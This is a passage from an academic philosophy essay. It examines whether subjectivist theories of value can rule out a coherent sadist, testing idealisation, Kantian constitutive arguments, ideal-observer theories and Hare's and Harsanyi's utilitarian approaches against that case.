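Reitsma also thinks that hypothetical desires create new problems. He quotes Donald Hubin, who imagines that becoming vividly aware of some facts about number theory might, through a quirk of physiology, make a man want to put pebbles in his navel. This hardly gives the man a reason to look for pebbles. In another of Reitsma's cases, a man who has always stood up for underdogs has temporarily lost heart. Vivid information about victims of injustice might revive his wish to help them, or persuade him that the problem is too big for him. The man at the pond might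 likewise picture the child's terror and want to get away from it.

Jurjako replies that Reitsma idealises without admitting it. He finds it hard to see what "rationally advisable" could mean except what a rational and better-informed person would advise. That adviser can take Sippy's fear of waiters into account without sharing it. Jurjako also asks why subjectivists should treat certain desires as basic and beyond revision, when people sometimes lose or change them after reflection.

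Reitsma has the better argument about the petrol. An act can be the best way to get what someone wants without an ideal adviser to recommend it, just as a road can be the quickest route without an ideal surveyor to recommend it. But this method only corrects mistakes about means. A student who wants to be a surgeon for its own sake, but would lose that desire after a week in an operating theatre, is wrong about the end itself. Reitsma holds that a basic desire gives a reason by default and that only the agent's other desires can disqualify it. On that view, if none of the student's other desires disqualifies his desire to be a surgeon, he has a reason to apply to medical school today.

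The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders of idealisation have failed to see that it can play very different roles. Correcting people's beliefs about means is certainly different from changing what they want for its own sake, and Reitsma's method does only the first. But Enoch could still object to it. Sobel quotes his comment on a similar view of Hubin's, that counting only intrinsic desires needs a philosophical rationale just as idealising does. A subjectivist who adopts Reitsma's method also can't appeal to what a better-informed sadist would want.

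### Who chooses the procedure?

Philosophers stipulate that Caligula has a complete and consistent list of what he prefers for its own sake, so an idealiser can add the facts without changing the list. Real people have conflicting desires, half-formed principles and moods, which an idealiser has to turn into a consistent ranking. Different methods may produce different rankings. A subjectivist could specify the method without mentioning the person's attitudes, or let it depend on the person's actual attitudes or on idealised ones.

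Full information is the most promising method of idealisation that doesn't refer to anyone's attitudes. If there are no independent facts about value, a person who knows every other fact has nothing left to learn. But no human brain could hold that much. Suppose Martin the baker acquired a brain the size of a galaxy and learned everything. He might lose interest in bread and in his rival's shop, and want the universe filled with slow vibrations in enormous crystals. He might say that these are a bit like friendship, but that nobody with an ordinary brain could see why they matter.

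The ordinary Martin would rather have a park with children playing in it. On the full-information view, this preference is a serious mistake. The enormous Martin may have seen what Martin cared about all along, or he may have become someone else with strange tastes. A realist could say that the answer depends on whether the vibrations are good. A subjectivist has to find the answer in the change itself, and nothing about the change seems to settle it. Few owners would decide what to do with their dog by asking what it would want if its brain were enlarged in the same way.

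Information can also change people in ways they would now resist. Ruth, a nurse, has spent her life looking after other people. A certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her, although it contains no falsehoods or bad arguments. If her ideal self has full information, that information presumably includes whatever she would learn from the novel. She now thinks reading it would be a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes.

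A rule excluding any influence that works regardless of its content, as a drug or a hypnotist might, would not exclude the novel, which works because of its content. It would also exclude some innocent influences, such as growing up in a particular town, since most people who love their home town would have loved another if they had grown up there.

The order in which people learn things may matter too. Suppose another novel turns readers into devoted altruists, and whichever of the two Ruth reads first leaves her immune to the other. A fully informed Ruth has read both, but she could be an egoist or an altruist depending on which she read first. The requirement of full information doesn't favour either order. Even with full information, she may have to choose between conflicting desires. If Hume was right that facts alone can't determine what people should want, more facts won't settle the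 choice.

Ruth's actual attitudes might determine which idealisation to use. She could say that she doesn't trust books that change people in this way, so her ideal self hasn't read this one. That answer is in the spirit of subjectivism. But she may also think that people should read things that challenge them, and then her attitudes conflict about the method that was meant to resolve her conflicts. It is also unclear why her opinions about self-improvement should have authority over everything else she cares about, a problem familiar from second-order desires.

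A worse problem is that this approach makes the agent's opinions about method infallible. Suppose a man in a sect approves only of reflection that avoids outside books. If he is improved only by his own standards, he will stay ignorant permanently. Most idealisers would say that he wouldn't want to reflect that way if he knew more, but then they are judging his method by his idealised attitudes rather than his actual ones.

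This is circular, because someone still has to say how to idealise those attitudes. It is like the members of a club who can't agree on a voting system deciding to use whichever system the best voting system would select. Requiring that people approve of their method after going through it rules out very little. The egoistic Ruth would recommend the novel to her friends, and a man whom kidnappers had brainwashed into cruelty might be grateful to them.

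Ruth could add safeguards, such as ten copies of herself who spend a thousand years checking each step of her reasoning. But a hundred copies might catch something that ten missed, and others could check the copies' work. If realism is true, stopping early only risks a mistake about what is valuable. But idealising subjectivists think the outcome of the procedure makes things valuable, so on their view stopping at a different point could change what is valuable relative to Ruth.

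### Adding empathy

Someone who wants to exclude the sadist might add empathy to the procedure. If empathy means knowing what another person feels, Sobel's argument supports adding it, because a man who doesn't know what his victim feels doesn't fully know what he is choosing. But this kind of empathy wouldn't exclude Caligula, who already has it and uses it to choose his methods.

Empathy can also mean being moved by another person's pain to want it to stop. With enough of this kind of empathy, Caligula would give up torture, but only because the procedure had given him a different preference. A philosopher with the opposite aim could add malice to the procedure and turn Ruth into a sadist. Most people would object that malice, unlike empathy, distorts people's judgment. I agree, but a subjectivist needs to defend that claim without assuming that other people's suffering is bad.

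The most interesting defence is that the two kinds of empathy are inseparable. Perhaps nobody can fully represent another person's pain without feeling a little of it, and to feel pain is partly to want it to stop. This may be true of many people, but wanting one's own discomfort to stop is different from wanting the other person's pain to stop. A torturer distressed by his victim's screams could relieve his own discomfort by wearing earplugs. And the argument from the coherent sadist requires only that an agent who understands pain without sharing it is possible.

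Parfit asked whether "thinking clearly" is a definition or a prediction, and the same question applies to the kindness of an ideal agent. Other popular additions raise similar doubts. Calmness is one example, since a calm person may underrate an injustice that an angry one sees clearly.

A subjectivist can fairly include concern for others in the idealisation of people who value it. The ashamed Helen wishes she were more forgiving, so a kinder version of her can reasonably count as an improvement by her own standards. The same would apply to the man at the pond if he wished he cared about strangers. But Caligula doesn't wish to be kinder, and by his standards pity would be a corruption.

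### Vagueness and partial agreement

A subjectivist can accept that there is no single correct procedure. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are bald. Martin's possible ideal selves may disagree about the crystals, but it is unlikely that many of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks. If so, eating bricks would be a mistake for him. One could make this more precise as follows:

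An outcome is clearly valuable relative to an agent if the agent would intrinsically prefer it after every acceptable idealisation, and clearly not valuable if the agent would not do so after any of them. If the agent would prefer it after some acceptable idealisations but not others, there may be no definite answer.

This is a sensible reply to the complaint that idealisation is vague. It still relies on some standard for "acceptable", but perhaps that standard can be vague too. Learning what is in one's glass is plainly an idealisation, unlike a blow to the head. Nobody knows how much the remaining procedures agree. If they disagree about most of the choices Ruth cares about, the theory will be little help to her.

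The reply does not rule out the sadist, because it concerns agreement between versions of one person, not between different people. Caligula's preferences were coherent from the start, so his ideal selves have fewer conflicts to resolve than Ruth's do. They may well all agree that he should torture people. The theory would then give Caligula a definite reason to torture, while leaving it unsettled whether Ruth should keep caring for her patients.

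### Deferring to an ideal self

Suppose Ruth discovers that the idealising procedure she trusts most would make her cruel. A subjectivist who uses that procedure has to say that cruelty is valuable relative to her and that her present horror at it is a mistake. Ruth might reply that the result only describes how the procedure would change her, just as she could describe how getting drunk would change her. She can still ask whether the result should affect what she values now.

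Deferring to an ideal self may also fail to settle what to do. If Ruth thinks she should do whatever her ideal self would do, and her ideal self thinks so too, then the ideal Ruth can consult only herself. One of them has to want something or make a decision. Subjectivists can avoid this problem by appealing to desires, which people often have without choosing them. But when Ruth's desires conflict, she may still need to choose between them.

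Some people sympathetic to subjectivism conclude that values are partly a matter of choice. On their view, Ruth can treat her possible ideal selves as advisers and decide how far to trust each one. This is closer to existentialism than to the idea that she discovers true values she already has. It removes the need for one privileged procedure, but it also gives up much of what made idealisation attractive, because Ruth no longer has a fixed standard by which her most considered choices could be wrong. It also leaves Caligula free to ignore the advice of a possible self who has become kind.

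## Arguments that valuing anything commits an agent to valuing others

Some philosophers think Caligula's own reasoning commits him to valuing other people, even without the advice of a kinder possible self. He makes plans, compares methods and considers other people's suffering worth the effort of causing it. On their view, this is enough to make his cruelty incoherent.

Philosophers call these arguments constitutive because they start from what it is to be an agent or to value something. If they succeeded, they would apply to every possible agent, however strange its tastes, without needing moral facts independent of agents. *Practical Reason Not as Such* (Walden 2018) describes the resulting dispute between Kantians such as Korsgaard and Humeans such as Street.

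### What every agent needs

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that people who act want to succeed, and that success generally requires freedom and well-being. He defines freedom as the ability to control one's behaviour by unforced choice. Well-being includes the ability to act and to keep and develop one's capacity for achieving purposes. Bauhn points out in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) that someone who wants to swim the English Channel and someone who wants to write a philosophical treatise both need freedom and well-being.

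Gewirth thinks every agent must accept the following:

1. I act for a purpose, which I regard as good.
2. I can't achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being, so I must have them.
3. So other people ought at least not to interfere with my freedom and well-being. In other words, I have a right to them.
4. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
5. So every agent with purposes has the same right, and I ought not to interfere with theirs.

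"Good" in step 1 need not mean morally good, since a thief regards the money he is after as good. The right in step 3 is only prudential, because it rests on the agent's own purposes. In Gewirth's *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, rights become moral only at the last step, when the agent must uphold other people's interests as well as his own.

The argument depends most on step 3, the move from needing something to having a right to it. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021) starts defending this step by supposing that it is false. If I deny that others ought to leave my freedom alone, I accept that they may take it away, and so that it is permissible for me not to have it. But I have already said that I must have it, which looks like a contradiction.

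If "must" only expresses a need, an agent can think he must have something without thinking that others ought to let him have it. A footballer must have a clear shot if she is to score, but she doesn't think the defenders ought to get out of her way. Caligula can think about his freedom in the same way. He needs it and will post guards to keep it, but he doesn't believe that anyone else has a reason to let him have it.

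Gewirth could answer that the "ought" in step 3 is prudential too. Caligula would then be claiming only that others ought to leave him alone from the standpoint of his own purposes, and perhaps he should accept that. But if he generalises it, he gets only the claim that he ought to leave his victims alone from the standpoint of their purposes, which he already knew. To reach a conclusion that binds him, Gewirth needs Caligula to claim a right that gives other people reasons whatever their own purposes are, and Caligula can coherently decline to do so.

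If he did claim such a right, he might say that he has it because he is emperor, which would challenge step 4. Gewirth replies that the emperor would need freedom just as much if he lost the throne. Bauhn strengthens this reply by arguing that a prudent person knows her purposes may change, so she wants to protect what she would need for almost any purpose, not only what she needs to climb the Matterhorn this summer. Bauhn thinks this leads the prudent person to identify with agents in general.

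It may well lead her to care about her freedom as an agent and not just as a mountaineer. But Bauhn grants that taking an interest in other people's projects is compatible with manipulating or coercing them. A prudent emperor who fears losing his throne has a reason to build thicker walls, and perhaps to make a few treaties, but he can do both without believing that anyone has a right to anything. Beyleveld says that agents cannot reject Gewirth's principle without contradicting that they are agents, but this is true only if they have to claim the right.

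Gewirth's argument also gives less support for a duty to save the drowning child, because the man at the pond isn't interfering with her. Gewirth needs a further argument to get from a right against interference to a right to be rescued.

### What gives an agent's ends their value

Korsgaard's endorsement test allows the proud Helen to persecute Simon unless a further argument about humanity succeeds. Humanity here means the capacity to determine one's ends by rational choice. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, restates the argument, which she takes from Kant and which runs roughly as follows:

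1. A rational agent can't pursue an end without regarding it as good.
2. Most of the things I pursue are not good in themselves. They are good because I choose them.
3. So in pursuing them, I treat my own humanity as a source of value.
4. So I must value my own humanity.
5. So I must value everyone's humanity.

The argument is well suited to its subjectivist audience, who can't reject step 2 the way a realist can, by saying that many ends are good in themselves.

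Critics have doubted the move from step 3 to step 4, since something can be a source of value without being valuable, just as a curator can choose every picture in an exhibition without being part of it. Korsgaard once relied on the general principle that a condition of all value must itself have value, but she now argues that valuing people normally consists in treating what they choose, or what is in their interests, as valuable. If I pursue something only because it is important to me, I am already treating myself this way, so I already value myself.

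Korsgaard argues that valuing anything commits an agent to valuing herself, and therefore to valuing others. But a mother who sits up all night with her sick son wants him to recover without thinking that his recovery matters because she matters. She would want it just as much if she thought herself worthless. Korsgaard can reply that the mother values herself in the sense that she acts on what is important to her. This repairs the argument but weakens its conclusion, because Caligula can admit to valuing himself in this sense without believing that he has any special worth, let alone one that his victims share.

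The most important step is from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's. A familiar question is why a person couldn't value only their own. Korsgaard thinks this question treats humanity as a valuable property, which someone might want to keep and develop in themselves, as a singer looks after her voice. On her reading of Kant, humanity instead gives whoever has it a certain standing and certain powers. This may be like voting, where a woman who thinks her ballot counts because she is a citizen can't very well deny that her fellow citizens' ballots count.

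But if she is Danish, she can also think that Peruvians' ballots count only in Peru. Caligula can likewise agree that each person's humanity turns that person's concerns into reasons for that person. Korsgaard grants that consistency alone requires him to admit that his victims' desires are reasons for them, just as his are for him, but doesn't require him to share their reasons. She therefore argues that reasons were never private.

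### Whether reasons are public

Korsgaard models her argument on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. Suppose a man writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation, which he could never, even in principle, describe to anyone. If the only thing that identifies the sensation is that it makes him want to write "S", he can't write it wrongly, and a sign that nobody can misuse has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks reasons are similar, because to call something a reason is to say that someone should act on it, which makes sense only if they could fail to. She concludes that reasons, like meanings, can't be essentially private.

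She also gives an everyday example. A student asks to talk to her teacher, who has a letter to finish and suggests three o'clock tomorrow. Most people would say that they are working out together what to do. If reasons were private, each would consult only their own reasons and announce the result, and the conversation would end when the announcements happened to match.

In Korsgaard's most important example, one stranger torments another, who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" She thinks the tormentor will realise that he would resent it as well as dislike it. To resent it is to think that the other person is obligated to stop. He would have this claim on others simply as a person, so he has to accept that other people have the same claim on him. She thinks he could avoid this conclusion only by hearing the question as mere noise, and that no one who knows the language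 can do this.

An egoist might reply that this shows only that people are susceptible to pressure from one another. A more serious problem is that someone can understand a reason without sharing it. Korsgaard allows that Wittgenstein's argument is compatible with a personal language that other people could in principle learn. By the same standard, reasons could be personal as long as other people could in principle understand them. Caligula's reasons meet this condition, since his victims know exactly what he is doing and why.

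Caligula doesn't have to feel resentment either. He can say that he would hate being tortured and would do anything to make it stop, but that he wouldn't think his torturer was neglecting an obligation. A torturer with Caligula's values would have every reason to carry on. This attitude is bleak but consistent. Korsgaard's argument requires Caligula to believe that other people owe him something, and he can deny it.

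Very few real people could. The proud Helen thinks Simon wronged her, so she already believes colleagues owe one another something, and she would find it hard to explain why she owes him nothing. The argument works best against people who complain of being wronged, who probably include most of the cruel people in history. It is weaker against the coherent Caligula, whom Gibbard raised in discussing Korsgaard's lectures, because he has no such complaints.

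Street would count resentment as one of the particular attitudes people happen to start with, not as something practical reasoning requires of everyone. Walden thinks this division is incomplete. He describes a man called Igor who joins a museum queue without ever considering walking past it. The norm of queuing shapes which options Igor takes seriously, but on Walden's view it is neither one of Igor's particular values nor a feature of practical reason as such. The habit of answering when someone calls might be similar. That would explain why reasons seem public to most people, but it would not provide an argument that applies to a sadist who had never acquired the habit.

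### Explaining one's own power to create reasons

Julia Markovits defends a different Kantian argument in *Moral Reason* (2014). She starts much closer to subjectivism than a realist would, because she thinks a person's reasons have to answer to what that person cares about. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, reconstructs her argument in stages, which I have divided slightly differently:

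1. What I value after rational deliberation gives me reasons.
2. I must have some explanation of why my valuing has this power.
3. It is not enough to say that each person's valuing gives reasons only to that person.
4. The best explanation is that I am valuable, and that what valuable beings rationally value is valuable.
5. Other agents are valuable in the same way, so what they rationally value gives me reasons too.

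"Rational" here concerns how an agent's ends fit together, so Markovits isn't assuming at the start that rational people are kind.

Markovits supports step 2 by imagining someone who thinks it a basic fact that she has reason to eat pomegranates if she values doing so, another basic fact that she has reason to play Parcheesi if she values that, and so on. Markovits finds this arbitrary and dogmatic. Sobel replies that an untidy set of beliefs need not be inconsistent. In any case, subjectivists can tidy it up by saying that people have a reason to pursue whatever they rationally value.

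The argument then depends on step 3, which rules out the subjectivist's explanation. Markovits argues that if something is a reason for me, a stranger must in principle be able to see how it functions as one in my circumstances. But a stranger can see this without having the reason himself. For example, a man who can't stand opera can understand why his sister, who loves it, has a reason to book tickets early.

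Markovits also suspects that I can recognise your reason to benefit your child only if I think that parents benefiting their children has a value that isn't just relative to you. Sobel points out that subjectivists accept that anyone relevantly like you would have a reason like yours, but deny that your values therefore give everyone reasons. Sobel finds no argument that they do, and a suspicion can't show that people who don't share it are incoherent.

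Markovits's other example is a man who cares only about collecting stamps and dismisses nearly everyone else's ideas about what is valuable. She thinks he lacks humility. Sobel agrees, if the man believes that his stamps matter to everyone and that other people's concerns do not. But the man could instead believe that his stamps give him reasons, just as his neighbour's roses give his neighbour reasons. He would then be treating his own values and his neighbour's the same way.

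Caligula can be just as modest, claiming no special authority for his own point of view. He can say that his wish to torture people gives him a reason to do it and that their wish to escape gives them a reason to run. He denies only that anyone's ends, including his own, matter in a way that gives everybody reasons, so he never infers "this matters" from "this matters to me".

Markovits thinks subjectivist views leave it mysterious why getting what we want should matter if we don't matter ourselves. Sobel answers that agents can matter on a subjectivist view. Even someone with no desires differs from a rock, because she would have reasons if she started caring about something. This is a rather thin way of mattering, but that doesn't help Markovits, because she needs Caligula to accept a stronger one.

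Sobel argues that Caligula can reject Markovits's view of value without contradicting himself. He doesn't claim to have shown that the view is false, and he expects some people to find it appealing. Caligula might not even have to accept her starting point. Sobel reports that Markovits now agrees her case for step 1 rests partly on judgments that some coherent agents might not share, though she thinks her later arguments work without it.

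### Smith's ideal agent

Smith used to argue that good reasoning would lead everyone to the same intrinsic desires. He now starts from the idea that some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A parasite, for example, is better or worse as a parasite depending on how well it feeds off its host. Smith thinks agents can also be better or worse as agents, because an agent is something that acts on its beliefs about how to satisfy its desires. An ideal agent does what he has most reason to do, and would still do so if circumstances were different, so his success isn't a fluke.

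Smith compares two accounts of what such an agent is like. On the Humean account, the agent is coherent, knows how to achieve his ends, and has self-control. Smith imagines an agent who pinches himself whenever he is about to act irrationally, so that the pain stops him. Even this agent could easily be thwarted, because his present choices may prevent him from getting what he wants later and other people may interfere. A Humean can suppose that the agent's desires happen to fit with everyone else's, that he is powerful enough to dominate other people, or that he never meets them, but in slightly different circumstances the agent would fail.

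Smith's alternative can be set out like this:

1. An ideal agent robustly does what he has most reason to do.
2. If two accounts of ideal agents are equally simple and explain as much, the better one is the one on which ideal agents succeed more robustly.
3. Ideal agents succeed more robustly if they all want everyone to be helped and want not to interfere with anyone.
4. So having these desires is part of being an ideal agent.
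5. An agent has reason to do what his ideal counterpart would want him to do.
6. So every agent has reason to help others and not to interfere with them, whatever he happens to want.

"Helped" means having the capacities to satisfy one's desires and to learn how to do so. Under this definition, the man at the pond would have a reason to save the child. The desire not to interfere has an exception for people whose own aims require interfering with others, so it doesn't protect Caligula from anyone who tries to stop him.

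The crucial move is from step 3 to step 4, where what would be good for a community of agents becomes a standard for each member. Caligula would do better if nobody interfered with him, but it doesn't follow that he would do better by not interfering with others. Smith's own example of a parasite suggests the difficulty, since the best parasite is hardly the one that harms its host least.

Smith replies that part of being an ideal agent is living among other ideal agents, and that the same standard applies to all of them. He could add that tyrants are less secure than they think, and that the real Caligula's guards murdered him. But Caligula could respond to that risk by choosing more loyal guards. If they stay loyal, he may succeed very reliably, and he can deny that his success as an agent depends on a standard designed for everyone's success.

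It is also odd to use robustness to decide what people have reason to do. A teacher could make her students more likely to pass by setting an easier exam, but they wouldn't be any better at mathematics. Similarly, agents might succeed more robustly on Smith's account because he has changed what counts as success. A Humean can say that, for Caligula, acting on the desires Smith adds would be a failure.

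Smith begins with an agent who avoids undermining his own future abilities, then extends the same concern to everyone. This has some appeal, since an agent seems defective if he acts on Monday to thwart himself on Tuesday. But Sobel, criticising a similar move by Markovits, argues that a person's future concerns have a special claim to count among his reasons because he is the one who will have them. Most people think it makes sense to take more trouble to avoid their own future agony than a stranger's. Caligula can therefore protect his own future abilities without caring about anyone else's.

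Smith acknowledges that he hasn't shown that his account of ideal agents is the best one. He also considers a worry about vagueness, in connection with a 2016 critique of his view by the philosopher Michael Bukoski. Smith concludes that everyone has reason to help, not to interfere, and otherwise to do what they want, but this doesn't settle exactly what these reasons require or how much each one weighs. He thinks people can fill in the details by agreeing on social rules or doing more moral philosophy.

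That answer is sensible for how much to give to charity, but it is less reassuring in Caligula's case, because his reason not to interfere has to outweigh everything he wants most. Smith says that the ideal agent's desire not to interfere must be suitably strong, but he has to show why it must be strong enough to stop Caligula.

### Why be an agent?

Each of these four arguments needs a premise that a coherent sadist such as Caligula can reject. He can deny that his needs give other people reasons, that anyone owes him anything, that his ends matter to anyone but him, and that an agent must be judged by what would help all agents succeed. None of these denials conflicts with anything else he believes or wants. Someone may find a better argument, but Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency Revisited*, defends an objection that would apply to that one too.

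Even if nobody could be an agent without caring about others, Caligula could still ask why he should be an agent. He might be happy to be a "shmagent", Enoch's term for something as similar to an agent as possible but without whatever agency is supposed to require. Similarly, someone who moves chess pieces because he likes how they look won't care if you tell him that he has broken the rules and isn't really playing chess. Caligula might have some independent reason to be an agent, but then the requirements of agency couldn't explain all reasons.

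A common reply is that agency, unlike chess, isn't something people can give up. Sleep only interrupts it, and choosing to end one's life is itself an action. Enoch discusses versions of this reply by Velleman and Luca Ferrero. Ferrero adds that no one could raise the objection from outside agency, since a person who asks for reasons is already an agent.

Enoch answers that being unable to stop caring about something doesn't show that one should care about it. He calls himself a grudging patriot. The flag and the national anthem move him, even though he thinks patriotism is unjustified and has tried to stop. He also thinks it doesn't matter whether anyone can consistently raise the objection. A philosopher who submits a paper arguing that philosophers shouldn't write papers is in an awkward position, but her colleagues still have to answer her arguments.

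Velleman has another reply, based on his view that actions aim at self-understanding. He thinks that a person who asks from within agency why they should have this aim can get an answer, because it makes sense to try to make sense of oneself. But if they ask from outside any such framework, he thinks their question is incomplete, like "How can I play well?" when no game has been specified. Enoch points out that "Why should I care about understanding myself?" doesn't sound incomplete, as "How can I play well?" immediately does. Velleman would need a very successful theory of action to show that this appearance is misleading, and Enoch doubts that Velleman's theory has enough advantages over its rivals.

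Enoch suggests a reply that he thinks constitutivists had not yet developed. Perhaps to have a reason is just to be related in the right way to the aims of agency, much as some religious believers hold that to have a moral duty is just to be commanded by God. If so, there would be no further question about why those aims provide reasons.

Enoch is right that people can't justify an aim just by showing that they are stuck with it. But the argument from the coherent sadist works only if such an agent is possible, and a proof that every agent must care about others would rule that out, even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Critics of subjectivism would then have to replace the sadist with a shmagent who plans and tortures exactly as Caligula does. Defenders of constitutive arguments could reply that this creature has no reason to torture anyone, because only agents have reasons, but then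 it would also have no reason to stop.

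## Impartial standpoints and the counting of everyone's preferences

Philosophers who appeal to impartiality think moral goodness depends on everyone's preferences, or on what someone who took no side would prefer, so Caligula's wishes count for no more than anyone else's. Unlike defenders of constitutive arguments, they don't need to find some commitment of Caligula's own that would make him care about his victims.

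These philosophers can still agree with subjectivists that nothing would be good or bad in a universe where nobody cared about anything, but they disagree with them about whose caring matters.

### The ideal observer

The American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with approval. He gave the observer these traits:

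- It is omniscient about non-ethical facts.
- It is omnipercipient, meaning that it can vividly imagine all those facts, including what each person feels.
- It is disinterested, so it has no stake in the outcome and no favourites.
- It is dispassionate, so anger or infatuation doesn't sway it.
- It is consistent.
- It is normal in other respects.

Firth left ethical facts out of the observer's knowledge to avoid circularity. If the observer already knew which acts were right, its approval would only report that they were right. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe quotes Firth's remark that any plausible account of such an observer will be "a partial description of God".

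Unlike the advisers that idealising subjectivists describe, Firth's observer isn't an improved version of the person it judges. Caligula's adviser may be as cruel as he is, while Helen's may be kind. The same observer judges both Caligula and Helen, so an act can't be right for one of them and wrong for the other merely because they want different things.

It is less clear that the observer would condemn torture, because kindness is not on Firth's list. Someone who wanted every creature, himself included, to suffer equally would be impartial, and he could also be consistent and know all the facts. An observer who cared about nobody would be impartial too. So the verdict on torture depends heavily on the observer being normal in other respects. Normal people tend to pity a person in agony when they have nothing to gain from it, so Firth probably gets the right answer about Caligula. But that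 answer depends on what human beings happen to be like. If Firth had added kindness to the list instead, he would have decided in advance that suffering counts against an act.

Ben-Moshe objects instead that Firth's observer is so remote from human beings that it is hard to know how it would react, or why its reactions should bind anyone. He prefers the impartial spectator described by the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith, which people construct from ordinary experience. They learn to judge themselves by noticing how others react to them, then find that some onlookers are misinformed or have a personal stake. Because they want to deserve praise, not just receive it, they imagine an onlooker who knows the facts and has no stake. For example, a woman whose neighbours wrongly blame her for a fire may ask what someone who had seen it start would think of her.

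A spectator constructed in this way might share the prejudices of the society it came from. Adam Smith noticed that manners admired in Russia would have seemed barbarous at the French court. Such differences in manners are fairly harmless, but a spectator imagined by slaveholders might weigh the slaveholders' interests fairly against each other and ignore those of the slaves. Ben-Moshe answers that people can go on to imagine a universal spectator, who could be anybody and who considers everyone an act affects. He regards any narrower limit as arbitrary. Most people would now agree, but a slaveholder who drew a narrower limit could know all the facts and apply his rule consistently. The objection that he has left out people who count is therefore a moral judgement.

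### Prescribing for every position

The British philosopher R. M. Hare tried to derive impartiality from the meaning of moral words, without relying on human sympathy. He sets out the argument in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams. Hare thinks moral judgements are prescriptive, so someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is telling herself to do it. He also thinks they are universalisable, so her judgement covers every situation exactly like her own, whichever position she might occupy in it.

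Suppose Helen judges that she ought to spread her rumour about Simon. She must then prescribe that someone should spread the same rumour in an exactly similar case in which she has Simon's position and his preferences, including his wish to keep his good name. Hare tells her to imagine being in the position of each person affected in turn, and to do what she would wish done for her overall. He thinks this leads her to give equal weight to equally strong preferences, and so to choose whatever satisfies people's preferences most in total. This is a form of preference utilitarianism that counts the preferences people would have if they were informed and unconfused.

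The argument is least effective against someone who would accept the same treatment in his victim's place. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare called this person a fanatic. His example is a Nazi who wants Jews killed and sincerely accepts that he should be killed too if he turns out to be Jewish. Such people are rare, since most persecutors would make an exception for themselves, but the fanatic does prescribe the same treatment for every position.

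In the later essay, Hare answers the fanatic by separating the Nazi's role as moral judge from his role as one of the people affected. As judge, the Nazi must set aside his own desires and ideals, except to count them alongside those of everyone else affected. On this view, an ideal is just one more desire, and it makes no difference whose it is. The Nazi's ideal must therefore be weighed against his victims' wish to live, and it is outweighed unless it is stronger than all the desires against it.

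Hare's rule that people must set their own ideals aside requires much more of the fanatic than consistency. He knows he would want to live if he were in his victim's position, but he can deny that this determines what he should now prescribe for that case. Consider a student who pledges a tenth of her lifetime income to charity. She foresees that at fifty she will want to keep the money, even when she is thinking clearly and has all the facts, and she judges that she ought to pay anyway. She doesn't seem to be misusing "ought". If she isn't, the fanatic's mistake can't be about the meaning of "ought" either. Hare's rule looks more like a demand for fairness than a rule of language.

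Hare grants that a Nazi with intense enough desires ought to get what he wants, but he thinks it obvious that no actual Nazi had desires that strong. He argues similarly that a sadist's victim usually suffers more than the sadist gains, that sadists can often find other pleasures or be cured, and that letting them do as they like would have terrible side effects. Hare thinks people shouldn't trust their horror at imaginary cases where none of this is true. He compares moral education to the work of an all-knowing archangel bringing up ordinary children. The archangel would teach them firm principles suited to situations they are likely to meet and make sure they felt repugnance at breaking them, but those principles could give the wrong answer in a bizarre case.

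Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, points out that the Nazis needn't have extraordinary desires if there are enough of them. However much each victim suffers and however little each Nazi gains, some ratio of Nazis to victims would make the Nazis' total gain exceed the victims' total suffering. Chang also thinks that people can reflect on such a case at leisure and still refuse to give any weight to the pleasure of persecuting someone. Hare has shown that their refusal might be a side effect of their upbringing, but not that it is. Chang's last point is the most damaging because it doesn't depend on a fantastical case. Counting racist preferences could change the outcome of a close decision about segregation or immigration.

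### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi, in another essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, reaches a similar theory by treating moral judgement as a choice under risk. He imagines a millionaire who prefers capitalism to socialism because he is rich under capitalism. This is a personal preference, not a moral judgement. But if the man had to choose between the two systems with an equal chance of ending up in any position in society, Harsanyi thinks his choice would be a moral judgement, because he couldn't favour himself.

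If there are *n* people with utilities U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ, the chooser has a 1/*n* chance of being each of them. His expected utility is therefore

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / *n*,

which is the average utility in the society. A chooser who maximises expected utility will rank societies by that average.

To do this, he has to compare one person's utility with another's. Harsanyi thinks people make such comparisons all the time. For example, a family with one nut left at the end of a trip has to decide who needs it most. Each member imagines being the others, with their tastes and upbringing, and assumes that people otherwise react in much the same way. Nobody can verify this assumption by looking into another person's mind, but Harsanyi points out that people rely on the same assumption when they believe that others have feelings at all.

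Now suppose that *n* sadists could torture one victim. Compared with leaving the victim alone, the torture would cost the victim 100 units of utility and give each sadist 1. There are *n* + 1 people in all, so the impartial chooser has an *n*/(*n* + 1) chance of being a sadist and a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of being the victim. The expected value of the torture is

*n*/(*n* + 1) × 1 + 1/(*n* + 1) × (−100) = (*n* − 100)/(*n* + 1).

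| Number of sadists | Chance of being the victim | Expected value of the torture | Expected value if the sadists' gains don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 51 | −0.98 | −1.96 |
| 100 | 1 in 101 | 0 | −0.99 |
| 200 | 1 in 201 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The chooser would reject the torture if there were 50 sadists and accept it if there were 200, even though the victim suffers the same amount in both cases.

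The victim's loss from torture may be far more than 100 times as large as a sadist's gain. Harsanyi measures utility by the risks people would take, so a ratio of 100 means that a chooser would accept any chance of being the victim below 1 in 101. If people would demand better odds, the ratio must be higher. But a higher ratio only raises the number of sadists needed to outweigh the loss, to a million and one if the ratio is a million.

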